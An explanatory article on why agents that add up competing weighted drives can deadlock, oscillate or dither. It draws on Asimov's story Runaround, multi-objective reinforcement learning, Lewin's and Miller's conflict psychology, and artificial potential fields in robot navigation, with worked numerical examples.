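# When Agents with Competing Weighted Drives Get Stuck: Deadlock, Oscillation and Dithering

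## How an agent that adds up competing drives can fail to act

An agent is anything that chooses what to do, such as a person, an animal, a robot or a piece of software. Most agents have more than one goal, and the goals conflict. A delivery robot, for example, has to reach the customer and keep out of traffic. Designers often settle such conflicts by scoring each option against each goal, multiplying each score by a number for how much that goal matters, and adding up the results. The agent then takes the option with the highest total. This usually works, but sometimes the agent stops before reaching any goal, or keeps changing course until it is too late to reach one.

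The plot of Isaac Asimov's short story *Runaround* (1942) depends on this failure, and Asimov explains the mechanism in detail. Two engineers, Powell and Donovan, have come to Mercury with one modern robot, Speedy, to see whether an abandoned mining station can reopen. The photo-cell banks that protect them from the sun are failing, and they need selenium for the repair. Donovan sends Speedy to a selenium pool seventeen miles away. Five hours later, the robot has not come back. Donovan tracks its position by radio for two hours and finds that it has circled the pool four times.

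Asimov's robots follow three laws. A robot may not injure a human or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm; it must obey human orders, except where they conflict with the First Law; and it must protect itself, as long as this does not conflict with the other two. (Asimov credited the editor John W. Campbell with formulating them in a conversation of December 1940, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Laws of Robotics*.) Powell uses the Second and Third Laws to work out what has happened to Speedy. Donovan thought the errand routine and gave the order without urgency, so the pull towards the pool is weak. Speedy is a very expensive model, so its makers strengthened the Third Law, which makes the pull away from danger strong. Volcanic gas at the pool contains carbon monoxide, which attacks iron, and the danger grows as the robot gets closer. At a certain distance the two pulls are equal. Speedy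 moves forward when it is farther out, where the order is stronger, and backs off when it is closer in, where self-protection is stronger, so it ends up circling the pool at the distance where they balance.

The engineers first try to break the loop by raising the danger. They have jars of oxalic acid thrown behind Speedy, where the heat turns the acid into more carbon monoxide. Speedy bolts away from the pool, slows down as the gas drifts off, and goes back to circling. Powell realises that strengthening the pull of either law can "only change the position of balance". So he walks out into the sunlight, too far to walk back. Because a human is now about to die, the First Law comes into play, and Speedy breaks out of the loop to carry him to the shade. Donovan then sends Speedy to a different pool with orders to get the selenium "at all cost", and the robot is back in forty-two minutes.

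If the laws are read literally, none of this should happen. Self-protection counts only where it does not conflict with an order. Speedy has an order, so it should walk into the gas, however casual Donovan's tone and however expensive the robot. The laws as worded form a strict ranking, called lexicographic after the way a dictionary sorts words, where the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) describes such priorities as "non-compensatory", meaning that no gain on a lower objective makes up for a loss on a higher one. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) uses Asimov's laws as an example and argues that there is in general no straightforward way to express such a ranking as a single reward number without sometimes giving the agent a reason to put the lesser objective first.

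Powell explains that each law sets up a "potential" in Speedy's brain and that the larger potential prevails. Normally the potential behind an order is larger than the one behind self-protection, so the robot behaves as if the laws were ranked. But its brain only compares potentials, and two potentials can be equal. Writing for computing professionals in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, Roger Clarke (1993) studies the stories and concludes that the laws "are not absolutes" and that their force varies with the robot's programming, its circumstances and its earlier instructions. Even the First Law is a quantity in *Runaround*, though one so large that nothing in the plot can offset it.

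### Drives, weights and sums

A drive, in what follows, is one of several objectives that push an agent's choice, such as obedience or self-preservation. Its weight is the number that sets how much it counts, and the weighted sum is the total after multiplying each drive's score by its weight and adding. With two drives, the total for an action a is

total(a) = w₁ × obedience(a) + w₂ × safety(a)

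Suppose a step towards the pool scores +1 on obedience and minus the local danger on safety, where danger runs from 0 far away to 1 at the pool. An ordinary robot might have weights of w₁ = 2 for obedience and w₂ = 1 for safety. At the pool's edge, a step forward totals 2 − 1 = +1, so the robot walks in. Speedy's weights are roughly the reverse, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2, because his order was casual and his manufacturer was cautious. Far out, where the danger is 0.1, a step forward totals 1 − 0.2 = +0.8. Near the pool, where the danger is 0.9, it totals 1 − 1.8 = −0.8. Somewhere in between, the total is zero. This is a balance point, a state in which the pulls of the drives cancel and the agent has no net push in any direction. Its distance from the pool depends on how the danger falls off with distance.

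This kind of sum is also used outside fiction. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) uses one to trade off safety, time and energy in truck driving decisions. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, define it in the usual way, with weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, and warn that the choice of weights heavily influences which solution the agent finds.

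What the agent adds up matters a good deal. Speedy adds the current strengths of two opposing pulls, the order drawing it forward and the danger driving it back. Other agents add forecasts. The terms for these forecasts come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which software learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. A state is the agent's situation, such as its position and surroundings. A policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each state. A value function gives the total future reward the agent expects from a state or action if it follows a given policy from then on, with later reward counting for less.

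The discount factor, written γ, determines how much less a delayed reward counts. It is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies the reward by it once for every step of delay. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 that lies three steps away counts as 10 × 0.9³, or about 7.3. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) also interprets discounting as if the agent had a probability of 1 − γ of dying at each step and earning nothing more. With a γ of 0.9, that is a one-in-ten chance of death per step, which gives the agent a reason to prefer earlier rewards.

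Speedy would act differently if it could forecast the results of its actions. Suppose that, after weighting and discounting, delivering the selenium is worth 10 and the damage from a quick dash through the gas counts as −4. The dash then totals +6, going home empty-handed totals 0, and circling forever in corrosive gas totals less than 0. An agent that compares these totals goes in and gets the selenium, whereas one that adds momentary pulls never does, because inside the circle the next step forward always scores below zero and the agent's sum includes nothing beyond that step.

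Looking ahead would have saved Speedy, but an agent that adds up forecasts can still get stuck. A designer may train a separate value function for each drive, calculated as if that drive alone would control everything the agent does later. When these forecasts are added together, waiting can look better than pursuing any single goal. Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, describe agents that then stay put indefinitely or keep moving among a few states without finishing anything. They stress that the options are not tied and that adding randomness does not help.

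### Deadlock, oscillation, dithering and near-ties

In a deadlock, the agent stays where it is, or within a small set of states, and completes no goal. A swimmer on the high board who will neither jump nor climb back down past the queue is deadlocked. A deadlocked agent can still move, as Speedy, the robot in Isaac Asimov's "Runaround", does when it keeps running round the same circle.

Oscillation is sustained movement back and forth around a balance point. On a cold night, someone beside a bonfire steps closer until their face stings, steps back until they shiver, and steps closer again. Speedy, the robot in Asimov's *Runaround*, circles the danger, moving along the line of balance rather than back and forth across it. This is easy to mistake for oscillation. For *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) had a language model write dilemmas from its recollection of science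 fiction, and in one of the model's two versions of *Runaround* the robot keeps turning towards the danger and away from it.

Dithering means switching between goals so often that the agent completes none of them, or none in time. For example, a traveller leaves a half-packed suitcase to look for a passport, gives up on the passport to phone for a taxi, goes back to the suitcase, and misses the train. Each task was easy, and the traveller may never have come near a balance point, but repeatedly dropping and restarting tasks made the traveller late.

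In a near-tie, an agent's options score almost equally. This does harm when the agent takes too long to choose or reopens the choice at every step. But a shopper who finds two brands of tinned tomatoes about equally good loses little by grabbing either. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), which discusses replacing Asimov's ambiguous laws with numerical values for outcomes, lets the machine flip a coin in a tie. Clarke quotes Asimov's later novels, which describe both a robot that freezes under two contradictory orders of roughly equal force, a condition known as "roblock", and a more sophisticated design that picks one side unpredictably and sticks to it.

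Clarke treats *Runaround* as a case of Buridan's ass, the donkey that is equally hungry and thirsty and dies because it cannot decide whether to eat or drink, but the comparison only partly fits. The donkey has two good options, either of which would end its trouble, while Speedy is both attracted and repelled by a single place. Speedy's next step forward and next step back are nearly tied, but the whole courses of action, fetching the selenium and going home, are not. A coin flip would save the donkey, but if it sent Speedy a step inward, the greater danger there would send it back out. Clarke also suggests that a deadlocked robot could move a short distance in any direction and reassess. That wouldn't free Speedy either, since it went back even after the engineers' jars of acid had moved it much farther.

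### When an agent counts as stuck

Here, an agent counts as stuck if it is failing to complete its goals and could carry out some course of action that scores better than what it is doing, either on its own total or on the total its designer meant. Someone waiting at a bus stop is finishing nothing but is not stuck, because waiting may be the best thing they can do. A robot with a broken leg is damaged rather than stuck if it can't carry out anything better. Without the condition that the agent is failing to complete its goals, every mistake would count as being stuck.

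Speedy fails the test. Circling brings in no selenium and corrodes the robot, which is limping by the time the engineers return with the acid. Going home would bring in no selenium either, but it would stop the corrosion, so its total is higher whatever the weights are, provided they are positive. The test also mentions the designer's total because the obedience drive might give credit for being near the pool. Circling would then beat going home on obedience, and perhaps on Speedy's own total, but Donovan asked for selenium, and a robot that is merely near it is no use to him. The designer's total is also needed for the agents that Laroche and colleagues describe, whose faulty sums give waiting the highest total.

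The test does not require knowing which alternative is best, and people's judgments don't seem to require it either. Sermanet and colleagues asked three raters about their oscillating version of Speedy. All three called it undesirable for the robot to continue the loop and trust that it would resolve itself. They disagreed about whether the robot should retreat for good or force its way through, but all three accepted sending a distress signal. This evidence is thin because it comes from three people answering one question. The robot had also learned from the language model that the crew's survival depended on the errand, which raised the stakes. In Asimov's story, that knowledge would have triggered the First Law and ended the problem at once.

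A compromise can look like a stalemate because it leaves every drive partly unsatisfied. A truck that cruises at a moderate speed arrives later than it could and burns more fuel than it has to. Shah and Jeewa give the standard criterion for a good trade-off: no objective can improve without another getting worse. The truck may well meet it, because driving faster burns more fuel and driving slower takes longer. Speedy's circling does not meet it if obedience means delivering selenium. An agent can meet the criterion and still fail the test. If the owner cares about almost nothing but punctuality, a truck parked in a lay-by to save fuel meets the criterion, because it cannot improve its time without burning more, but it scores far below one that drives.

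Waiting is harder to judge because its value changes over time. Clarke considers a robot that sees a person in danger and could either act at once or pause to collect more data, which might lead to a better plan or reveal that other people are in worse danger. Pausing is sensible as long as the likely gain from knowing more exceeds the likely harm from the delay. After that, it becomes what Clarke calls "paralysis by analysis". He also discusses a robot ordered not to move or speak until it hears its name. At first it is not stuck, because its owner wants it to stay still. A person would notice if the call could no longer come and would get up, but a robot that takes the order literally might wait forever. Clarke points out that an intruder could disable a robotic security guard just by telling it to wait. Waiting would still be right by the guard's own total, which counts obedience to the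 last order, but by its designer's total the guard would be stuck as soon as the intruder walked past.

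## Points where opposing pulls cancel

An agent is on a straight track with a goal at one end. An order pulls it towards the goal with constant strength w. A danger at the goal pushes it back with strength k/d², where d is the agent's distance from the goal in metres and k is a number for how much the danger counts. Halving the distance therefore makes the push four times as strong. Speedy, the robot in Asimov's *Runaround*, was in roughly this position, although Asimov gave no formula for how the danger from the gas changed with distance.

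The order and the danger cancel where w = k/d², so the balance point is at

d = √(k/w)

With w = 1 and k = 100, the agent stops 10 metres from the goal. If something pushes it in to 8 metres, the danger rises to about 1.56 while the order stays at 1, so the agent moves back out. If something pushes it out to 12.5 metres, the danger falls to 0.64 and the agent moves back in. A balance point is stable if small displacements shrink, as they do here, and unstable if they grow.

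If outward pushes count as positive, a balance point is stable when the slope of the net push is negative there, because a displacement in either direction then produces a push in the opposite one. The net push here is k/d² − w, and its slope is −2k/d³. This is negative at every distance, so the balance point is stable whatever the weights. At 10 metres the slope is −0.2, so each metre of displacement produces a corrective push of about 0.2.

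Changing a weight moves the balance point. If k goes up fourfold, to 400, the agent stops at 20 metres. If w goes up fourfold instead, it stops at 5 metres, and with w at 100 it stops at 1 metre. No order can bring it to zero, because the danger in this formula grows without limit as the agent gets closer. Real dangers usually have a ceiling. If this one never exceeded 100, an order stronger than that would outweigh it along the whole track and the balance point would disappear. Any weaker order would still leave the agent short of the goal.

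### The lowest point, a local minimum and an unstable tie

The same pulls can be written as a cost for each position, where lower is better. The order adds a cost of w for every metre still to go, and the danger adds k/d, which gets steeper towards the goal at exactly the rate of the push. The total is

cost(d) = w × d + k/d

and the agent's net push always points towards lower cost. With w = 1 and k = 100, the numbers are:

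| Distance from goal (m) | Push from danger | Net push | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.00 | 3.00 outward | 25.0 |
| 8 | 1.56 | 0.56 outward | 20.5 |
| 10 | 1.00 | none | 20.0 |
| 12.5 | 0.64 | 0.36 inward | 20.5 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.75 inward | 25.0 |

The agent's total penalty is lowest at the balance point, where it is 20, and higher at every other distance, including those not in the table. A planner that examined every position on the track would therefore choose to stand at 10 metres. Random noise in the agent's movements would push it around that spot, but it would drift back. The agent is stuck only by its designer's total. Its own sum includes no credit for reaching the goal, and more searching won't correct that.

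Now suppose the errand ends 1 metre from the danger, and finishing it takes 90 off the cost. Standing there costs 1 + 100 − 90 = 11, which is less than the 20 at the balance point. This makes the balance point at 10 metres a local minimum, a state with a lower total cost than all its neighbours but a higher cost than some state farther away. The pushes around 10 metres are unchanged, so an agent that only follows them still stops there. But an agent that looks ahead will now find the goal, and a large enough random disturbance could carry another agent there, although its cost would first rise from 20 to almost 101.

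An observer who sees a robot standing at 10 metres cannot tell which of these problems it has without knowing how the robot's sum scores the finished errand. The robot needs a better search if the finished errand scores better than standing still, but the sum itself has to change if the errand scores worse.

An unstable tie holds an agent in place only until something disturbs it. Suppose an agent is midway between two goals 20 metres apart, with no danger present, and each goal attracts it with strength 100/d², where d is the distance to that goal in metres. Both pulls equal 1, so they cancel. If the agent drifts 1 metre to the left, the left-hand pull rises to 1.23 and the right-hand pull falls to 0.83. The difference carries the agent farther left until it reaches that goal, delayed only by a slow start.

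### Why descent settles, and what makes an agent swing

An agent that always moves in the direction of its net push, at a speed proportional to that push, is moving downhill on the cost, which is called gradient descent. It can stop at a balance point but can never go round in a cycle. The cost changes at a rate equal to its slope multiplied by the agent's velocity. Since the velocity is proportional to minus the slope, this rate is proportional to −(slope)², so the cost falls whenever the agent moves. To complete a cycle, the agent would have to return to an earlier position and therefore to an earlier cost, which is impossible if the cost has been falling the whole time. The same argument works in any number of dimensions.

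Cancelling pulls explain why an agent stops, but not why it swings back and forth. One possible cause of the swinging is that the agent moves in jumps. Suppose it measures the net push, moves by that amount times a fixed step size, and measures again. Close to the balance point in the example, each jump multiplies the agent's displacement from that point by 1 − 0.2 × step size. With a step size of 2, this factor is 0.6, so the agent approaches the balance point gradually from one side.

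With a step size above 5, the multiplier is negative, so the agent overshoots the balance point. An agent with a step size of 8 that starts at 11 metres lands at 9.6, then 10.3, 9.9 and 10.1, and the swings die out. With a step size above 10, the agent doesn't settle, because each jump near the balance point leaves it farther away than the last. An agent with a step size of 12 that starts at 11 metres eventually jumps between about 8.2 and 14.2 metres indefinitely. The swings stop growing because the slope of −0.2 applies only near the balance point.

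The step-size limits of 5 and 10 depend on the weights. If a designer raises w from 1 to 4 to bring the agent closer to the goal, the balance point moves in to 5 metres, where the slope is −1.6. The agent then overshoots with any step size above 0.625 and fails to settle with any above 1.25. An agent with a step size of 2 settles at 10 metres when w is 1 but oscillates when w is 4, and it doesn't reach the goal in either case.

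Delay has a similar effect. Suppose the agent moves smoothly, at a speed in metres per second equal to the net push, but acts on old readings of the danger and its own position. By a standard result for delayed feedback, it settles without oscillating if the readings are less than about 1.8 seconds old. With older readings it oscillates before settling, and beyond about 7.9 seconds it does not settle.

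Momentum can also carry an agent past the balance point, because a moving body keeps moving when the net push on it is zero. Without friction, a cart that starts from rest at 11 metres would roll back and forth between there and 9.1 metres, where the cost is the same. Friction makes the swings die away.

On open ground, the balance points form a ring of radius 10 metres around the goal, and every point on it carries a penalty of 20. The order and the danger push the agent only towards or away from the goal, so neither moves it along the ring or holds it in place there. A steady wind, or any other push along the ring, is enough to keep the agent circling without changing its penalty.

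The proof also assumes that the cost of each position stays fixed. If the danger fades and returns, or if the agent's weights change as it tries and fails, an agent that always moves to a lower-cost position can return to places it has left.

### Lewin's three kinds of conflict

Psychologists described people and animals in terms of opposing pulls well before anyone built a robot this way. In *Field Theory in Social Science*, Kurt Lewin (1951) treated behaviour as the result of forces acting on a person in their situation as they see it. He defined a conflict as a situation in which these forces are opposite in direction and about equal in strength. He called the pull of an attractive thing a positive valence and the push of a repellent one a negative valence. This allows for three basic conflicts, which psychologists now call approach–approach, avoidance–avoidance and approach–avoidance.

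Lewin's example of an approach–avoidance conflict is a three-year-old trying to rescue a toy swan from the waves at the seashore. The swan attracts the child from far away, but the waves frighten the child only at close range, so the force away from them drops quickly with distance. Lewin drew the two forces as curves that cross at a point of equilibrium, and he reported that children can be seen "wavering around this point" until circumstances change or they decide.

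The balance is stable because the fear fades faster with distance than the attraction does. If the attraction faded faster, the balance would be unstable. Suppose the order in the worked example pulled with strength 100/d² and the danger pushed with a constant strength of 1. They would still cancel at 10 metres, but an agent at 9 metres would go all the way to the goal, and an agent at 11 metres would retreat for good. Lewin thought that negative forces usually diminish much faster than positive ones, though he added that the rate depends on the thing itself and differs between a dangerous animal that can move about and an unpleasant object that can't.

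In an approach–approach conflict, such as a choice between a picnic and a game with friends, the balance is unstable as long as each option attracts more strongly from nearby, as with the two goals 20 metres apart. Lewin observed that nothing in such a conflict drives a child to leave, and that children try to have both things if they can. The balance would be stable if the pulls grew with distance, like those of springs. An agent 1 metre left of the midpoint would then be pulled more strongly by the right-hand goal, return to the middle and stay there, reaching neither goal. An agent penalised for the square of its distance to each of two goals behaves this way.

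A child who must either do a disagreeable task or be punished faces an avoidance–avoidance conflict. EBSCO's *Conflict (psychology)* calls this a stable equilibrium, because whichever option the person moves towards becomes more repellent and drives them back. This is true only along the line between the two options. If two dangers of the same strength replace the two goals in the earlier example, an agent 1 metre off centre along that line feels a net push of 0.41 back towards the middle. But if the agent steps 5 metres sideways off the line, it gets farther from both dangers, its cost drops from 20 to 17.9, and the two pushes together drive it farther out. Lewin called this "leaving the field" and gave the example of a child who runs away from home. He concluded that a threat of punishment works only if the adult also closes off every other way out, which makes the situation like a prison.

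Promising a reward for a disagreeable task raises the same difficulty, because the child looks for a way to get the reward without doing the task. Lewin preferred to change how the task feels. For example, a child who dislikes sums may do them willingly while pretending to run a shop. In the worked example, this would mean turning the danger into a second attraction, which removes the balance point where the agent could get stuck.

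Lewin also described circling like Speedy's. He found that children who cannot reach a goal become restless and tend to move along the line where the forces balance. One eighteen-month-old who wanted a toy behind a circular barrier went round and round the barrier. Lewin explained the restlessness as an expression of tension, a tendency to get away from the present situation. Because only movement along the line meets no resistance, the tension leads to circling, supplying a sideways push that two cancelling pulls cannot provide by themselves.

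Lewin reports experiments by Fajans in which children between one and six tried to get something they could not reach. After several failures the obstacle itself became unpleasant, and the line of balance moved outwards until the child left. After a while the attraction became stronger than the aversion again and the child came back, usually for a shorter attempt. Eventually the child gave up for good. A child who follows the strongest force at each moment can go back and forth like this because every failure changes the forces. Some children instead stood below the goal with an arm raised, making no real attempt to reach it.

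### Miller's gradients and Brown's rats

The American psychologist Neal Miller turned Lewin's sketched curves into a theory that he could test on rats. According to the biographical entry *Miller, Neal Elgar*, he began with an observation he made while testing one of Freud's ideas. He trained hungry rats to run down a short alley for food and then gave them an electric shock at the food. On later runs they went part of the way and stopped, farther from the food if the shock had been stronger.

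Miller's *Comments on Theoretical Models*, an essay from the early 1950s, sets out five assumptions that account for this:

1. The tendency to approach a goal gets stronger as the animal gets nearer.
2. The tendency to avoid something feared also gets stronger as the animal gets nearer.
3. Avoidance rises more steeply than approach.
4. A stronger drive, such as greater hunger or fear, raises the whole curve.
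5. When two incompatible responses conflict, the stronger one occurs.

He called the two curves gradients. The third assumption is the stability condition from the previous section, applied to any two curves that cross. Without it, the theory would predict that rats either run all the way to the food or stay away from it, and would not explain why they stop partway.

Judson Brown tested the first four assumptions in 1948. He trained one group of hungry albino rats to run down a short alley to food, and a second group to avoid the place in the same alley where he had given them shocks. Each rat wore a small harness connected to a recording device. When the harness stopped the rat at a chosen point, the device measured in grams how hard the rat pulled.

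Miller reports that all four predictions held. Hungry rats pulled harder when Brown stopped them nearer the food, and frightened rats pulled harder when he stopped them nearer the place of the shock. The pull away from the shock increased more steeply as rats got closer than the pull towards food did. A stronger shock during training increased the pull away from the shock at both the near and far points, and more hours without food increased the pull towards food.

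These measurements are good evidence about each drive separately, but none of the rats was in a conflict, since one group had learned only to approach and the other only to avoid. Testing whether a rat stops where the curves cross required both drives in the same animal. Miller says those experiments also came out as predicted. The rats went partway and stopped, and they went closer when they were hungrier or less afraid.

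Drugs could also lower one of the curves. Conger found that alcohol weakened frightened rats' pull away from the place of the shock more than it weakened hungry rats' pull towards food. Rats in the full conflict were then more likely to go back to the food after an injection of alcohol than after one of salt water. Bailey and Miller found that after being given sodium amytal, a sedative, cats in a similar conflict started eating again where they had been shocked.

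Miller's fifth assumption is that the stronger response wins. Lewin instead combined the forces into a single resultant, so an animal near the balance point would feel hardly any net push and would slow to a halt. Both rules put the balance point in the same place, but they predict different movements around it. In the worked example, an agent that obeys only the stronger pull moves inwards with a strength of 1 at 10.1 metres and outwards with a strength of 1.02 at 9.9 metres. It never slows down, so it keeps crossing the balance point however small its jumps are. Brown's measurements cannot show which rule is right, because they were not taken with both pulls acting at once.

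Miller also assumed that the animal's fear where it stops equals the height of the avoidance curve there. In the worked example, raising w from 1 to 4 moves the agent's stopping point from 10 metres to 5 and increases the danger's push there from 1 to 4. Lowering k from 100 to 25 moves the stopping point just as far but leaves the push at 1. In Miller's version the approach curve slopes too, so fear increases somewhat in both cases, but it increases more when a stronger approach drive brings the animal closer.

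He used this to explain why psychotherapists found it better to reduce a patient's avoidance than to urge the patient on. His evidence for that claim was the general experience of therapists, which is much weaker than the evidence from experiments on rats in harnesses.

### Later tests and criticism

The theory depends on avoidance weakening more steeply with distance than approach does, and Miller offered a reason for this. Fear is a learned drive that the surroundings trigger. As a rat moves away from the place where it was shocked, the surroundings look less like that place, which weakens both the fear and the learned response of running away. Hunger comes mostly from inside the body and stays about the same wherever the rat is, so distance weakens only the learned response of approaching.

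Miller and Murray tested this reasoning with two groups of rats. They trained the first with a strong shock and tested it without any, so that only fear motivated the rats. They trained the second with a weaker shock and tested it with the shock on, so that the rats were in pain. The first group pulled harder in the original setting, but the second pulled harder in a different one.

This supports the explanation but limits how widely the theory applies. If avoidance is steep because fear is learned, then avoidance that comes from present pain may not be steep, and approach that depends on a learned desire may not be flat. Miller acknowledged that some responses classed as avoidance might not fall off more steeply than those classed as approach. Avoidance need not be steeper in a machine either, because the designer decides how each drive changes with distance. Whether the machine gets stuck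 partway, runs into the danger or flees depends on those choices.

The shape of the curves is less certain than their direction. Brown compared a near point with a far one, which gives a slope but not the shape between the two points. Miller drew straight lines for convenience and said that his conclusions didn't depend on them. *Approach-Avoidance Conflict* (1970) measured the running speed of 16 male rats over successive stretches of a 20-foot runway with a sugar solution at the end. The approach gradient had a curved component as well as a straight one. This is consistent with Miller's theory, which requires only that both curves fall with distance and that avoidance falls more steeply.

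Results with children are less straightforward. Lewin cites H. F. Wright, who had nursery school children pull a marble towards themselves and found no consistent increase in speed as it got closer. Both children and animals also slowed down markedly just before they reached a goal. Lewin's explanation was that someone who is sure of getting a thing already has it psychologically. If he is right, physical distance is a poor measure of how strongly a person is drawn to something, and it isn't enough to predict where they will stop.

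Some evidence from people supports the difference between the kinds of conflict. Lewin reported that choices between two unpleasant options take longer than choices between two pleasant ones, and attributed this to their different equilibria. *Miller (1944) revisited* (2011) followed this up with three experiments in which 291 people used a joystick to approach things they liked and avoid things they disliked. They moved more slowly in avoidance conflicts than in approach conflicts. A stable balance point would have this effect, because it resists movement away from the middle. But people may also move slowly towards something unpleasant out of reluctance, and movement times do not separate the two explanations.

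The theory is still in use. *Cognitive models facilitate real-time inference of latent motives* builds on it to model how people control their distance from another player in a computer task. The model subtracts an avoidance gradient from an approach gradient. According to the paper, the resulting movement often either swings around the crossing point or gradually settles there. As the step-size calculation showed, the same pair of gradients can produce either pattern.

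A more serious objection is that an animal stopped by conflict is doing more than adding up its pulls. If it were only adding them, a conflict between two weak drives would look the same as one between two strong drives, since the net push is zero in both. Lewin pointed out that people in these two situations are in very different states, because emotional tension grows with the strength of the opposing forces even when they cancel. The textbook chapter *Motivational Conflicts* lists sweating, blushing and defecating among the signs of strong conflict, and mentions that researchers count a rat's droppings to measure its anxiety.

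Corr (2013), in *Approach and Avoidance Behavior*, describes evidence for two separate avoidance systems. One makes an animal escape from things that hurt or threaten it. The other inhibits behaviour when the animal detects that its goals conflict. On this view, a rat that halts partway down the alley may have detected the conflict and inhibited its own movement. An agent that keeps only the total of its drives couldn't detect the conflict, because its total at the balance point is zero, as it would be with no drives at all. It would also have to keep the size of each pull.

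## Robots steered by attraction and repulsion

Engineers have steered robots by adding up attractive and repulsive forces since the 1980s, so forces that cancel out are a practical problem for them. Before then, a planning program usually computed a robot's collision-free path, but it ran far more slowly than the robot could react. Khatib (1986), in *Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance for Manipulators and Mobile Robots*, moved much of this work into the robot's fast control loop by using imaginary forces. The goal attracts the robot, each obstacle repels it, and the robot follows the sum. Khatib called this an artificial potential field. He demonstrated it on an industrial arm that used a camera to track and avoid moving obstacles.

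The method gives every position a cost, and the robot moves downhill. The standard formulas are

attraction cost = ½ × kₚ × D²

repulsion cost = ½ × η × (1/ρ − 1/ρ₀)² if ρ is below ρ₀, and 0 otherwise

D is the distance to the goal, ρ is the shortest distance to the obstacle, and ρ₀ is the range beyond which the obstacle has no effect. The numbers kₚ and η are the weights of the two drives. The slopes of these costs are the forces:

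pull = kₚ × D

push = η × (1/ρ − 1/ρ₀) / ρ²

The pull works like that of a spring, weakening as the robot nears the goal. The push is zero at the edge of the obstacle's range and grows without limit as the robot approaches its surface. If there are several obstacles, the robot adds up their pushes. Khatib also included a braking force proportional to speed, so that the robot would settle instead of rolling back and forth.

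### A robot enters a U-shaped obstacle

Three walls form a U that opens to the west. The back wall is 4 metres long, each side wall is 3 metres long, and the goal is 3.5 metres east of the back wall. The robot starts outside the U, on its centre line and 6 metres west of the back wall. With kₚ and η both at 1 and ρ₀ at 1 metre, the forces on it are:

| Distance from back wall (m) | Pull east | Push west | Net force |
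|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.5 | 0 | 9.5 east |
| 3 | 6.5 | 0 | 6.5 east |
| 1 | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 east |
| 0.8 | 4.3 | 0.39 | 3.91 east |
| 0.6 | 4.1 | 1.85 | 2.25 east |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 | none |
| 0.4 | 3.9 | 9.38 | 5.48 west |

The robot heads straight for the goal and enters the U at 3 metres. The side walls are each 2 metres away, too far to affect it. The back wall begins to push at 1 metre, and at half a metre the push equals the goal's pull, so the robot stops.

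This balance point is stable in every direction. If the robot drifts 0.3 metres north, the back wall still pushes it due west, but the goal now lies slightly to the south and pulls it back with a force of 0.3. The potential is 8.5 at the balance point and at least 21 everywhere in the opening of the U, so a robot that only moves toward lower potential can't get out.

Without the side walls, a flat wall would still stop the robot at the same spot, but the robot could get around the end by climbing to a cost-function value of about 11.

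Khatib acknowledged that in a cluttered environment, local minima can lead to "a stable positioning of the robot" before it reaches its goal. He expected a slower planner to deal with this by supplying intermediate goals, while the potential field guided the robot between them.

An obstacle close to the goal causes a different error by pushing the lowest point of the landscape away from the goal. Northwestern University's *Virtual Potential Fields* shows this in a landscape with three obstacles. In the example above, if the goal were half a metre in front of a wall, the robot would stop about 0.3 metres short of it. A better search wouldn't help, because the robot would already be at the lowest point of the landscape.

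### Why Koren and Borenstein gave the method up

Koren and Borenstein used a potential field method on CARMEL, a 125-kilogram robot that could travel at 0.8 metres per second. In *Potential Field Methods and Their Inherent Limitations for Mobile Robot Navigation* (1991), they identified four problems that they considered inherent in the method: the robot gets stuck in traps such as U-shaped obstacles, fails to pass between closely spaced obstacles, oscillates near obstacles, and oscillates in narrow passages.

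CARMEL kept a map of 10-centimetre cells, each with a number for the confidence that it contained an obstacle. Every occupied cell nearby pushed on the robot with a force proportional to this number and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. The goal pulled with a constant force, and the robot steered toward the direction of the combined force.

When the pushes from separate obstacles are added up, they can stop a robot in front of a gap that is wide enough to drive through. Suppose the goal pulls with a strength of 1 and lies beyond two posts, each of which pushes with a strength of 1/d² at distance d. On the centre line in front of the gap, the sideways parts of the two pushes cancel, but the backward parts add up. If the posts are 2 metres apart, the backward push never exceeds 0.77, so the robot gets through. If they are 1 metre apart, the push peaks at about 3.1, and the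 robot stops about 1.3 metres before the gap, without reaching the middle, where the two pushes would cancel completely.

The oscillations come from delay. When CARMEL drives alongside a wall and drifts closer, the push increases and the direction of the summed force turns away from the wall. The robot steers towards this new direction, but only after its computer has taken a new sample and its steering motor has responded. Koren and Borenstein showed that it travels steadily only if

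N × V × (τ + T) < 1

Here V is the robot's speed, τ is the lag of the steering motor, T is the time between samples, and N is how many radians the direction of the summed force turns for each metre the robot moves towards the wall. The robot travels roughly V × (τ + T) before its steering responds. It therefore starts to oscillate if moving that far towards the wall would turn the direction of the summed force by more than one radian, or about 57 degrees.

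With CARMEL's top speed, a motor lag of 0.3 seconds and a sampling time of 0.065 seconds, that distance is about 0.29 metres. N rises steeply near the wall, and with an inverse-square push it becomes eight times as large when the distance to the wall halves. It is also large when the goal is almost directly behind the wall. Most of the pull then points into the wall and little along it, so a small change in the push greatly changes the direction of the combined force.

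In a corridor, both walls push. If each wall is L metres from the centre line and W is the robot's width, the condition for steady travel with an inverse-square push is

L³ > 4 × W² × V × (τ + T) × f

where f is the strength of the repulsion relative to the pull. Koren and Borenstein set f by driving CARMEL at full speed towards a small obstacle and finding the lowest value at which it just missed, which was 0.8 on average. With this value and a robot 0.8 metres wide, the corridor has to be about 1.7 metres wide. At half the speed, about 1.3 metres would be enough.

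Koren and Borenstein switched off CARMEL's ultrasonic sensors for the tests and entered the obstacles into its map by hand, so faulty readings could not have caused the oscillations. CARMEL drove fairly straight along a wall until it reached a break, then began to swing. It adjusted smoothly where one wall of a wide corridor jutted out, but in a narrow corridor the same disturbance set off swings that grew until it crashed. Koren and Borenstein thought that other researchers had missed the problem by working in simulation or with slow robots.

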